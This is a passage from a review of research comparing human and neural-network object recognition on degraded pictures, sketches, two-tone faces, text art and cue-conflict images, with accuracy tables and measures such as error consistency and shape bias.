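| Blur | 49.8 | 21.1 | 92.6 |
| High-pass | 48.5 | 18.9 | 78.4 |
| Phase noise | 57.4 | 23.3 | 81.4 |
| Rotation by 90 degrees | 78.5 | 36.5 | 89.0 |
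| Uniform noise | 45.6 | 6.2 | 80.3 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | not tested | 6.1 | 79.4 |

Every network trained on a particular kind of degradation beat people on that kind, often by more than 30 points. The degraded pictures therefore still held enough information to identify most objects, and an ordinary architecture could learn to use it. Much of the original failure came from domain shift, meaning that the test pictures differed from the training pictures.

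The skill rarely carried over to other degradations. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. The two look similar to people, but the network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 10.2% on uniform noise, and the one trained on uniform noise scored 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, where guessing would score 6.25%. The network trained on uniform noise scored only 8.1% on ordinary colour photographs, perhaps because its training pictures were all in greyscale at 30% contrast.

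Training on one kind of degradation sometimes helped with others. The network trained on blur scored 39.8% at low contrast and 46.6% with phase noise, compared with 13.1% and 23.3% for the network trained on ordinary photographs. But it did worse on high-pass images, scoring 11.9% instead of 18.9%, because those images contain little except fine detail, which a network trained on blur has learned to do without.

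Training on more kinds of degradation did not solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained two further networks, each on eight of the nine kinds of picture in the table. Both scored between 71% and 96% on the kinds they had trained on. The network trained without uniform noise scored 11.0% on it, and the one trained without salt-and-pepper noise scored 13.6% on that.

Differences in training data and task may explain why these results differ from those of Dodge and Karam, whose fine-tuned networks stayed below people. Dodge and Karam had only 250 training photographs, while the 2018 networks had roughly a quarter of a million. The ten breeds of dog are also harder to tell apart than the 16 everyday categories.

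Later evidence on transfer is more encouraging. SimCLR, a method of training networks without labels, alters its training pictures with random crops, blur and colour changes. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues found in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) that SimCLR networks did unusually well on noisy, low-contrast and high-pass images, even though the training alterations included none of these. Networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well, so the benefit came from the altered pictures. Training on a varied set of mild changes may therefore transfer better than training on a large amount of one degradation.

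Training on adversarial images slightly reduced the loss at 64 colours in De and Pedersen's test. In the 2021 study, however, networks with more of this training coped worse with random degradations, and a 90-degree rotation cut their accuracy by 50%.

### What larger training sets changed

The 2021 study compared people with 52 models on exactly the same images. Across 17 sets of images, 90 participants completed 85,120 trials, again seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. Twelve sets used adjustable or simple degradations adapted from the 2018 study. The other five were stylised photographs, sketches, silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

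By then the best models had overtaken people on 12 of the 17 sets. People still did better on blurred photographs, sketches, silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images. Blur was the only ordinary degradation of photographs among these five.

The size of the training set mattered most. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 55.9% accuracy across the 17 sets, while one trained on 940 million images averaged 67.7%. Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million images, reached 82.9%, well above people. In a statistical analysis of all the models, large training sets clearly raised accuracy, but vision transformers had no significant advantage over convolutional networks once the analysis accounted for training data.

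### Do people and networks fail on the same pictures?

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on completely different pictures. Comparing their answers picture by picture shows whether they do, but raw agreement is misleading. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time must agree on at least 90% of the pictures, even if they never make the same mistake. Error consistency corrects for this:

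κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is the share we would see, given their accuracies, if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 0 means observed agreement equals expected agreement, and a κ of 1 means both observers get exactly the same pictures right and wrong.

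Suppose a person gets 80% of the pictures right, a network gets 60% right, and they agree on 70%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the pictures and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the expected agreement is 0.56. That gives

κ = (0.70 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.14 / 0.44 ≈ 0.32

Out of 100 pictures, both would be wrong on 15, compared with 8 if their errors were unrelated.

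The table gives accuracy and error consistency with people for several models in the 2021 study, averaged over the 17 sets. ViT-L is a large vision transformer, and CLIP is an early vision-language model.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | about 1 million | 43.4 | 0.165 |
| ResNet-50 | about 1 million | 55.9 | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7 | 0.211 |
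| ViT-L | about 1 million | 70.6 | 0.222 |
| ViT-L | 14 million | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8 | 0.281 |
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9 | 0.169 |

More training data made ResNet-50 almost 12 points more accurate but left its error consistency with people nearly unchanged. Noisy Student was the most accurate of all 52 models, but its errors matched people's only slightly better than AlexNet's did. CLIP came closest to people, though its consistency with them was still well below the consistency between two people. To find out why CLIP stood out, Geirhos and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on labels produced by CLIP, and also combined CLIP's own training method with a ResNet-50. Neither brought the model closer to people.

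The averages combine two patterns. On the 12 sets where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. On the five where people did better, error consistency rose almost in step with accuracy. This difference may be partly arithmetic, because two observers with different accuracies cannot agree on every picture, so κ cannot reach 1. With accuracies of 80% and 60%, agreement can be at most 80%, which limits κ to 0.55. The limit rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people and falls as it moves further above it.

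Networks agree with one another much more than they agree with people. On the five sets of images (sketches, stylised images, silhouettes, edge images and cue-conflict images), the error consistency between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 ranged from 0.56 to 0.74. It was lower on every set between ResNet-50 and a copy trained on stylised images, ranging from 0.09 to 0.67. A network's training data therefore seems to affect its errors more than its architecture does. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere.

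### Measuring degradation by how hard it is for people

Averaging over many degradations is also a problem because their strengths are not comparable. Settings such as a blur of 7 pixels or a contrast of 5% don't measure how hard a picture is to recognise. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) put degradations on a common scale by measuring how much each one lowers people's accuracy. They reanalysed 14 of the 17 image sets from the 2021 study, with four participants in most conditions, and tested 31 models.

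They first convert each accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. The score for a degraded condition is then

Δ = (mean logit on degraded pictures − mean logit on undegraded pictures) / standard deviation of the logits on undegraded pictures

The mean logit on undegraded pictures was 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%), with a standard deviation of 0.28. The table shows the scores that follow if all participants have the same accuracy.

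| Accuracy of people | Logit | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 2.14 | 0 |
| 75% | 1.10 | −3.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

A blurred picture and a noisy one with the same score are equally hard for people, however different they look. Xu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the scores that divided the conditions into four groups, which they call regimes. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, which usually describes test images unlike those in training, but here it refers to difficulty for people.

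| Regime | Effect on people | Models with the most human-like errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Little or none | Not ranked |
| Near-OOD | Moderate loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and CNNs |
| Far-OOD | Large loss of accuracy | Vision-language models and vision transformers |
| Extreme-OOD | People can only guess | Left out |

Under mild degradation, people tended to fail on the same photographs, probably ones that were already a little ambiguous, and often chose the same wrong answer. Under severe degradation, their errors varied more from person to person. The difficulty of a condition affected the pattern of human errors more than the kind of degradation did, which is a good reason not to average results for mild and severe blur.

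To rank the models, Xu and colleagues combined error consistency with misclassification agreement, which measures how much more often than chance two observers give the same wrong answer on pictures they both got wrong. They then divided each model's combined score with people by the combined score among people. If those scores were 0.2 and 0.5, the ratio would be 0.4.

Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like across mild and severe degradation. Under mild degradation, CNNs matched people better than vision transformers did, even though the transformers were often more accurate. Under severe degradation, the transformers matched people better, and the CNNs' error consistency with people fell almost to zero for blur and uniform noise. Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. Some models came close on one measure, misclassification agreement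 under mild degradation, so people and networks may tend to give some of the same wrong answers.

The paper's introduction puts transformers ahead of CNNs under mild degradation and behind them under severe degradation, but the abstract, results and discussion give the opposite order. The statistical tests also support the opposite order, so the sentence in the introduction is almost certainly a mistake.

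Xu and colleagues suggest that mildly degraded pictures keep both texture and shape, so a CNN that relies on texture can give the same answers as a person who relies on shape, and that their answers diverge when degradation destroys the texture. This is plausible, but part of the result has a simpler explanation. The scale makes conditions equally hard for people, not for networks. A CNN that can only guess will be right or wrong at random, so its error consistency with anyone will be near zero, whatever features it uses. Ullman and colleagues' comparison on minimal recognisable images had a similar weakness.

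The model families differ in training data as well as architecture. The CNNs and most of the transformers were trained on ImageNet, while the vision-language models were trained on much larger collections of images and text. The transformer group includes an EfficientNet, which is convolutional and was trained on a larger dataset than the rest, though one model out of nine probably doesn't change the ranking.

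Researchers could use the scale to study colour quantisation. They could show people the same photographs in 64, 8 and 2 colours, match each palette to the level of blur or noise that is equally hard for people, and then test whether the two are also equally hard for networks.

### Current vision-language models

That study's vision-language models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which are several years old. In *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, Kim and Moon (2026) tested much newer ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Their 27 open and 6 proprietary models answered questions about text, charts, small details and object attributes. Kim and Moon lowered the resolution in six steps, down to 1/32 of the original width and height. They also applied blur, noise, JPEG compression and occlusion, which covers part of the picture, at five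 strengths each.

Before each test, the models were given examples at each strength of degradation and asked to predict their own accuracy. Of the 25 open models in the blur test, 24 predicted that blur would lower their accuracy, but 23 predicted too large a drop. Many predicted that they would get nothing right, but the questions were multiple-choice, and accuracy fell only to the level of guessing. GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted their drops in accuracy much better than the open models did.

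For nearly every model, the other models' average loss of accuracy predicted its loss better than its own prediction did. Current models therefore lose accuracy in broadly similar ways as pictures get worse, much as the older networks tended to fail on the same images. Under strong blur, many of them still do no better than guessing on such questions. But no people took these tests, and reading a blurred chart is a different task from naming a blurred dog, so the results don't show whether the newest models now recognise blurred objects better than people.

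### How fair are the comparisons?

The 200-millisecond limit makes people look worse than they are in everyday life. Geirhos and colleagues chose it to compare networks with the first rapid sweep of human vision, and in 2021 they acknowledged that people might do better with more time. Viewing time may matter most for degraded pictures, as it did for Biederman's damaged line drawings. A network that beats people under this limit might therefore not beat people who can look for longer. The limit gives less reason to doubt the early results in which people beat networks, because they did so despite it.

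A fixed list of categories affects the results of both people and networks. People don't have to know 120 breeds of dog, but they also can't answer "I don't know". For networks, the result depends on how researchers reduce 1,000 categories to 16. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet categories that belong to each everyday one. "Dog" covers more than a hundred of them, so a network that spreads its probability evenly will answer "dog". In 2021 they used the average instead, which removes this advantage. Adding up the probabilities may explain some of the bias towards "dog" and "bird" with phase noise, but not the bias towards "bottle" with uniform noise.

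Prior exposure to degraded pictures is the hardest condition to equalise. People have seen fog, rain and black-and-white films. In the 2021 experiments, they first practised on 320 undegraded pictures and got no feedback on individual answers during the test. The specialised networks of 2018 had trained on thousands of examples of the exact degradation in the test, so their better results show how much usable information remains in a picture rather than how well a network handles unfamiliar degradation. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images fall in between. Geirhos and colleagues think CLIP had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures than the ImageNet networks had, but few or no eidolons.

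Eidolons are among the fairest tests, because neither people nor networks are likely to have seen them before. In 2017 and 2018, people did far better than networks on them. By 2021 the best models had overtaken people on all three kinds of eidolon, so familiarity with this kind of degradation cannot easily explain all of the networks' progress.

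## Can networks recognise sketches, cartoons and two-tone pictures?

Networks trained only on photographs usually fail to recognise line drawings and sketches, even ones that people name almost as easily as photographs. Recent vision-language models do far better on some simplified pictures. Several name the animal in a sparse black-and-white picture at least as often as people do, but most of those models fail when text symbols form the animal's shape.

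### Silhouettes and edge images

In their silhouette and edge experiment, Geirhos and colleagues used 160 colour photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of their 16 categories. They converted the photographs to greyscale, silhouettes and edge images, and showed each picture to people for 300 milliseconds. AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, classified the same pictures.

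People and networks recognised almost all the colour photographs and did equally well on the greyscale ones. The networks were much less accurate than people on silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on edge images.

Networks do worse on edge images than on silhouettes, even though edge images usually show more of an object's shape because they include lines inside the outer contour. Missing shape therefore can't be the only problem. Edge images may be harder because thin lines on a blank background look even less like a photograph than a solid black area does. This domain shift led Geirhos and colleagues to make their cue-conflict images, whose statistics are closer to those of photographs.

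Even training on line figures may not make networks use them as people do, as Tang and Ley's polygon test suggested.

### Renditions collected from the web

ImageNet contains few drawings because its makers told annotators to collect only photographs. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a test set of 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and line drawings. Its makers searched mainly on Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", then paid online workers to pick out the pictures that showed a lighthouse. They left out most of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, partly because workers would have struggled to tell some of them apart in drawings, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

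ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 categories but only one style. It has about 50,000 black-and-white sketches, roughly 50 per category. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) includes both collections in its tests of vision-language models under domain shift.

A large network can do well on ImageNet-R. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that EfficientNet-L2, a very large convolutional network, got 17.4% of the renditions wrong, compared with 11.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The figures are not strictly comparable, because ImageNet-R has a fifth as many categories as ImageNet. The paper studies networks that keep learning from unlabelled test images, and this may have helped EfficientNet-L2.

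An average over ImageNet-R hides large differences between styles. A plush toy has depth, shading and a furry surface, while a line drawing has none of these. The same paper therefore introduced ImageNet-D, which separates real photographs, paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick doodles. Results on ImageNet-R correlated strongly with results on every ImageNet-D category except real photographs, where the correlation was almost zero.

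The real photographs in ImageNet-D also show that web collections are a flawed measure of how abstraction affects accuracy. EfficientNet-L2 got 29.2% of these photographs wrong, two and a half times its error rate on ImageNet's own. A new collection differs from ImageNet in its sources, framing and labelling, and these differences probably cause part of any drop in accuracy on a sketch collection.

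*COCO-O* (2023) applies the idea to object detectors. Its designers chose six kinds of picture and ranked them by how much colour, texture and shape they keep. Photographs taken in rain, snow or fog keep the most, followed by paintings, handmade objects, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Cartoons, which colour-quantised pictures resemble most, rank well below paintings but above sketches. The ranking is the designers' own judgement, and a detailed sketch can easily show more of an object than a crude cartoon.

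### The same objects as photographs, drawings and sketches

Researchers need pictures of the same objects in several styles to separate the effect of drawing from the effect of a new collection of images. For *From photos to sketches*, Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022) hired a professional artist to draw each of 42 objects twice, once as a careful line drawing with nearly the same contours as the object's photograph, and once as a looser sketch with less detail and some distorted proportions. Half of the objects were natural and half were man-made.

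In an online study, 480 people each saw pictures in only one style and named each object in one word. VGG-16 chose from ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and any subtype counted as correct, such as any breed for "dog". The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 96 | 90 |
| VGG-16 trained on photographs | 79 | 14 | 2 |
| VGG-16 trained on stylised images | 79 | 50 | 14 |

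With 42 objects, 14% is six correct answers and 2% is one. People recognised the drawings almost as well as the photographs, so the drawings contained enough information to identify the objects.

Singer and colleagues then looked inside the network to find out where recognition broke down. VGG-16 has five blocks of convolutional layers, each ending in a pooling layer that shrinks the image grid, and then three fully connected layers that turn the result into an answer. At a given layer, every picture produces a list of activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. For each pair of objects i and j in the same style, they calculated

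d(i, j) = 1 − r(aᵢ, aⱼ)

where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two lists and r is their correlation. A small d means that the layer treats the two objects as similar. The 42 photographs give 861 such distances, and so do the 42 drawings. Correlating one set of 861 with the other shows whether the layer arranges the objects in the same way in both styles. The correlation will be high if, for example, a cat is close to a dog and far from a hammer in both. It can be high even if a drawn cat and a photographed cat produce very different activations.

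The correlation between photographs and drawings rose until the fourth pooling layer and then fell sharply. The correlation between photographs and sketches followed the same pattern but was lower, and it was near zero just before the output. Drawings and sketches stayed similar to each other to the end. The middle layers therefore arranged drawn objects much as they arranged photographed ones, but the later layers did not.

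Some of the similarity does not depend on learning. A VGG-16 with random weights showed the same rise through the early and middle layers, though training strengthened it. The untrained network showed no fall in the late layers, so learning from photographs must have caused the fall.

The late layers kept some information about the drawn objects. A simple classifier could use their activations to separate natural from man-made objects within the drawings and within the sketches. A classifier trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs worked on neither. The late layers therefore represented drawn objects differently from photographed ones, in a form that the network's final layers could not use.

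Reliance on texture explains part of this. A VGG-16 trained on stylised images, in which a painting's surface replaces the object's own, got 50% of the drawings right and did no worse on photographs. Its late layers also kept more of the match between the two styles. Singer and colleagues then took the original network, froze everything up to the fourth pooling layer and retrained the rest on ImageNet-Sketch. The retrained network did about equally well on drawings and photographs, so the features learned from photographs were good enough for line drawings once the later layers had learned to use them. However, retraining also made the way the network grouped photographs less like the way people group them in similarity judgements.

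Neither remedy made the network good at recognising the looser sketches. In an earlier account of the work, *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks*, Singer, Seeliger and Hebart (2020) suggest that sketches may require an ability to process overall shape that such networks lack. They add that retraining on more abstract sketches might have worked. These findings concern one network design from 2014.

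### Two-tone and negative faces

Thresholding a photograph degrades it more than drawing it does, because the borders between black and white follow the lighting instead of the object's shape. *Convolutional neural networks lack human-level robustness* (Zhao, Parde and Tong, 2025) compared people with two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on the faces of ten celebrities. The networks were trained on FaceScrub, a collection of face photographs. The faces appeared as slightly blurred greyscale pictures or as two-tone Mooney images, and each kind also appeared in reversed contrast, like a photographic negative. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

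| Picture | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred greyscale | 97.1 | 96.7 |
| Blurred greyscale, reversed | 69.8 | 24.2 |
| Two-tone | 76.2 | 37.5 |
| Two-tone, reversed | 53.1 | 18.0 |

People and networks started with almost the same accuracy. When the pictures were reduced to two tones, people kept 78% of their accuracy and networks kept 39%. For both, reversing light and dark in the greyscale pictures did more harm than reducing them to two tones, even though reversal removes no information. Reversal turns shadows into highlights, which makes it hard to work out the form of a face from its shading. Similarly, Singh and colleagues found that swapping colour channels, which also removes no information, hurt networks more than removing colour.

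Zhao and colleagues reported these results in a short conference abstract without saying how many people took part. The networks are old, and people have an advantage with famous faces because they have seen them in many kinds of lighting and media. Still, small differences in procedure can't easily explain the gaps of 35 to 46 points.

### How much detail does a sketch need?

A sketch can be anything from a few strokes to a finished illustration. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) controlled the amount of detail by limiting the drawing time. More than 5,000 people each drew 16 objects online after seeing a photograph of each, with 4, 8, 16 or 32 seconds per drawing. This produced almost 90,000 sketches of 128 kinds of object. People used fewer strokes when they had less time.

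In a separate task, 1,709 people labelled about a tenth of the sketches. About a third of them had also drawn for the study, but nobody labelled their own sketches. Participants chose from 1,854 object names and could give up to five guesses for each sketch. Besides accuracy, Mukherjee and colleagues measured how far the answers spread, using entropy:

H = −(the sum of p(k) × log p(k) over all labels k)

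where p(k) is the share of answers that used label k. H is 0 if everyone gives the same label, and it grows as the answers spread over more labels. A third measure, from 0 to 1, shows how close in meaning the wrong answers were to the right one, and is about 0.5 when people pick labels evenly at random.

| Drawing time | Correct labels (%) | Entropy | Closeness of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
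| 4 seconds | 3.1 | 1.96 | 0.63 |
| 8 seconds | 8.2 | 1.81 | 0.70 |
| 16 seconds | 13.9 | 1.69 | 0.75 |
| 32 seconds | 19.9 | 1.56 | 0.79 |

These scores are far below the 90% that people reached on the sketches in Singer's study. A professional artist made those sketches, while people in SEVA drew theirs in seconds, nine out of ten of them with a mouse or trackpad. The scoring was also strict, because extra guesses lowered the share of correct labels. The closeness scores, however, show that even a four-second drawing gave viewers some idea of its subject, and that further strokes narrowed it down.

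Mukherjee and colleagues tested networks differently from the earlier tests in this section. They kept the trained layers of 17 networks fixed and fitted a simple classifier on top of each, using SEVA's own sketches. The classifiers were therefore trained on such pictures, and in effect they chose among 128 labels instead of 1,854. Their raw accuracy can't be compared with people's, so the useful evidence is whether the same kinds of sketch were hard for both networks and people.

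The networks resembled people to some extent. Like people, they became more accurate and less uncertain as drawing time increased. Networks whose accuracy varied across kinds of sketch in the same way as people's also tended to be uncertain about the same kinds. CLIP was among the most accurate and most human-like networks. But on all three measures, even the best network matched people much less closely than one group of people matched another.

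Mukherjee and colleagues also tested CLIPasso, a program that draws by adjusting a fixed number of pen strokes until CLIP's features for the drawing are close to those for a photograph. People recognised its drawings about as well as human ones. Viewers gave its 32-stroke drawings much the same labels as people's 32-second sketches, but the labels for its four-stroke drawings differed more from those for people's four-second sketches. CLIP's features evidently capture enough of an object's form to guide a recognisable drawing, but with only a few strokes they lead the program to draw different lines from the ones a person would choose.

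### Matching photographs to geometric cartoons

Pajot, Morfoisse and colleagues (2026), in *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, used even simpler pictures. Their set shows 24 items, such as a giraffe, a key and a runner, as photographs, as line drawings and as cartoons built only from segments, triangles, squares and ellipses. To test a network without giving it labels to choose from, they took its features for one picture, such as the photograph of the key, and ranked all 24 cartoons by how close their features were to those of the picture. They then recorded the rank of the matching cartoon, which would be 1 if it came first and would average 12.5 if the order were random.

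The best network, a vision transformer called DINOv3, reached an average rank of 2.2 over all pairs of styles. It was trained on about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Networks trained on larger sets generally did better, and those trained to assign labels did worse than those trained in other ways. These two effects are hard to separate because the largest training sets seldom had labels.

Pajot and colleagues conclude that networks fall short of people. They assumed that people would score a perfect rank of 1, because people recognise the drawings at once, but they did not measure this. The gap may therefore be smaller than it appears. The networks' task was also harder in one respect, because a person can name both pictures and compare the names, while the test used only the distance between features.

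Simple geometry does not seem to be the obstacle. In another of their experiments, which used eleven four-sided shapes, the pattern of similarities between shapes in the best networks had a correlation of almost 0.9 with the pattern in people. The highest correlation possible given the human data was 0.99. Linking an ellipse and a triangle to a fish is probably harder for these networks than telling one shape from another.

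### Vision-language models on sparse pictures and text art

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether models can assemble fragments into a whole. It tested 11 vision-language models on 2,813 pictures of 12 types, plus 800 ordinary photographs of animals for reference. Seven people answered a sample of the same questions. The table gives accuracy, in per cent, for the types most relevant to abstract pictures.

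| Picture type | Lowest and highest model | Average of models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal photographs | 74.4–81.4 | 78.4 | not tested |
| Sparse black-and-white animals | 53.6–88.2 | 76.6 | 71.4 |
| Animals in text symbols | 0–47.4 | 14.5 | 68.6 |
| Figures in coloured dots | 3.4–46.6 | 23.9 | 65.7 |
| Abstract portraits | 0–7.9 | 3.2 | 57.1 |
| Animals hidden in scenes | 0.7–5.0 | 2.4 | 80.0 |

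The sparse animal pictures closely resemble Mooney images. Pu and colleagues converted photographs to greyscale, raised the contrast, applied a threshold and then deleted some of what remained. Eight of the 11 models scored above the human average on these pictures, and six scored higher than they did on the photographs. For the text-symbol pictures, a program redrew photographs from the same collection as a grid of characters, with denser characters where the animal was darker or lighter than its surroundings. GPT-4o scored highest on these, at 47.4%, and four models failed on every picture.

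The human average for each type of question is rough because it comes from only 35 answers, five from each of seven people. A score of 71.4% is 25 correct answers, and the true figure could easily be 15 points higher or lower. The data therefore can't show that the best models beat people on the sparse animals, although they do rule out a large human advantage over those models. The gaps on text symbols and portraits are more certain. On text symbols, the best model is about 21 points behind people, and most are more than 60 points behind.

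Pu and colleagues repeated the comparison with new pictures in a second test. In each of 16 puzzles, people and three models had to select every tile in a grid of nine that contained a target. On the sparse black-and-white animals, people solved 57% of the puzzles and the models solved 83%. On the text-symbol animals, people solved 79% and the models solved none. Each type had only four puzzles, but the result agrees with the main test.

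The selection of pictures affects the comparison with photographs. Annotators removed pictures in which they couldn't recognise the animal, along with all-black and badly distorted ones, and kept 306 of 800 sparse pictures and 321 of 800 text-symbol pictures. The photographs used to make the remaining pictures probably had clearer outlines than the others. Pu and colleagues suggest that models did better on sparse pictures than on photographs because removing texture makes shape easier to isolate, but the models could also have done better because the selected pictures were easier to recognise. Comparing each sparse picture only with its own source photograph would distinguish between the two explanations.

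The portraits show public figures in stylised or distorted form, and a model earned credit only for giving the right name. Some models decline to name real people, whatever the picture looks like, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 named nobody in 328 portraits. Pu and colleagues did not report refusals separately or test ordinary photographs of the same people. The portrait scores are therefore the weakest evidence in the table, because they may reflect company policy as much as the models' ability to recognise people.

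### Why text symbols are harder than black patches

The wording of the question doesn't explain the failures on text art. Pu and colleagues told the models that the picture was made of characters, and asked them to ignore the characters and look at the overall shape as if from a distance. GLM-5V-Turbo, which had the highest score on the sparse animals, correctly noted that one picture consisted of text characters, but described the cow it showed as a portrait of a person with shoulder-length hair.

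*Perceptual Gaps* (2026), which tests text art as a way to keep automated programs out of websites, also found that current models struggle with it. The paper suggests that models classify such a picture by its local features instead of the shape formed by the density of characters. It also attributes the difficulty to a lack of training on the task.

The pattern in GestaltBench fits the first suggestion. Models did worst on pictures whose small parts had a meaning of their own. In text art each part is a readable character, and in the hidden-animal pictures each is a rock, a leaf or another plausible part of a scene. The individual patches in a sparse black-and-white picture mean nothing, so there is nothing to recognise except the animal. People can stop seeing the small parts by squinting or stepping back, and shrinking the image before giving it to a model might have the same effect.

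The limit on answer length may also have contributed to the failures. Pu and colleagues capped each answer at 1,024 tokens, the short chunks of text that a language model produces one at a time. Some recent models generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning counted towards the cap, a model might have reached the cap on a hard picture before giving an answer. This could help to explain why GPT-5.5 scored 0.9% on text art when the older GPT-5.1 scored 44.6%, though GPT-5.5 scored 72.9% on the sparse animals under the same cap.

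### Results for newer models

GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model in GestaltBench, and OpenAI has since released several stronger ones. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 2,876 questions about pictures. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it entered the set. A model passed a question if any of its three attempts was right.

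GPT-6 Astra passed 68.9% of the questions on recognising contours and 89.9% of those on recognising shapes. The slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol passed 24.6% and 61.9%, so this ability has improved quickly. The scores understate what models can do on everyday pictures, because Su, Lin and colleagues removed questions that models found easy. However, allowing three attempts raises the scores.

Su, Lin and colleagues include a picture of a panda within a pattern of zigzag stripes, similar to the hidden animals in GestaltBench. GPT-6 Astra answered "cat" twice and "tiger" once, and three other leading models also missed the panda on every attempt. Su, Lin and colleagues say these models use local cues, such as the shape of an ear or the colour of a stripe, without combining them into an outline. They chose the picture because all four models had failed on it, so it illustrates the error but doesn't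 show how common it is.

On more ordinary questions about pictures, models rarely all fail together. *HumanVQA* (2026) tested eleven strong models on 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly. All eleven solved 261 of them, and there were only two that nine or more models got wrong. The near-total failures on hidden animals are therefore unusual, and are probably due more to that kind of picture than to a general weakness in vision.

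*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on 544 questions that most people find easy. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try. The test also measures consistency by asking four versions of each question four times and counting the group as correct only if all 16 answers are right. GPT-6.2 Astra got 90.2% of the visual perception groups right, and Claude Fable 5.2 got 62.4%.

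An AI model attributed 73% of the wrong answers from 18 models to errors in visual perception, and a second AI model attributed 72%. The share is partly due to the choice of questions, because 58% of them include a picture and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about scenes, perception errors accounted for 53% of the failures of 24 models.

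More reasoning does little to fix these errors. When Kelly and colleagues switched Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low reasoning effort, its consistency score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and step-by-step tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. If a model misreads the picture at the start, it bases its further reasoning on that mistake.

Most of the visual errors in Humanity's First Exam have little to do with abstraction. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths, at 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects, at 23%. A model can recognise a sketched bicycle and still miscount its spokes. GPT-6.2 Astra's high score therefore doesn't show whether it would recognise a cow drawn in text symbols or a photograph reduced to two colours.

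## Which features do networks depend on?

Researchers disagree about why networks trained on photographs do badly on simplified pictures. Some think the networks recognise objects mainly by texture, which drawings and two-colour images lack. Others think the networks use shape, but mostly short stretches of contour rather than the whole outline. Either view would explain why networks fail on sketches, but each implies that different simplifications should do the most harm.

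### The cue-conflict experiment

The main evidence for the texture view is an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. In an ordinary photograph of a cat, the fur and the outline both indicate a cat, so a correct answer doesn't show which of them the network used. The experiment therefore used cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. The shapes came from the 160 object photographs in the silhouette experiment, and the textures came from 48 other pictures, three per category, such as a patch of elephant skin or rows of bottles.

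A style-transfer program merged the pictures in pairs by adjusting an image until its activations in a trained network resembled those of both sources. It kept one picture's shape by matching activations position by position, and copied the other's texture by matching only how strongly different features occur together across the whole picture, regardless of where they appear. This produced 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat with elephant skin. The instructions told participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

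Shape bias is the share of shape answers among the answers that match either cue:

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50's first answer was "Indian elephant".

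The shape bias score leaves out the many answers that match neither shape nor texture. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested another ResNet-50 on nearly the same images. The network gave the shape's category for 11.7% of them and the texture's for 48.4%, so its shape bias was 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. It gave some other category for the remaining 40%.

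### How training changes the bias

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a network can learn to rely on shape by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these stylised images had a shape bias of 81%. They made the training images with a different style-transfer method from the test images, so the network can't just have learned the quirks of one program.

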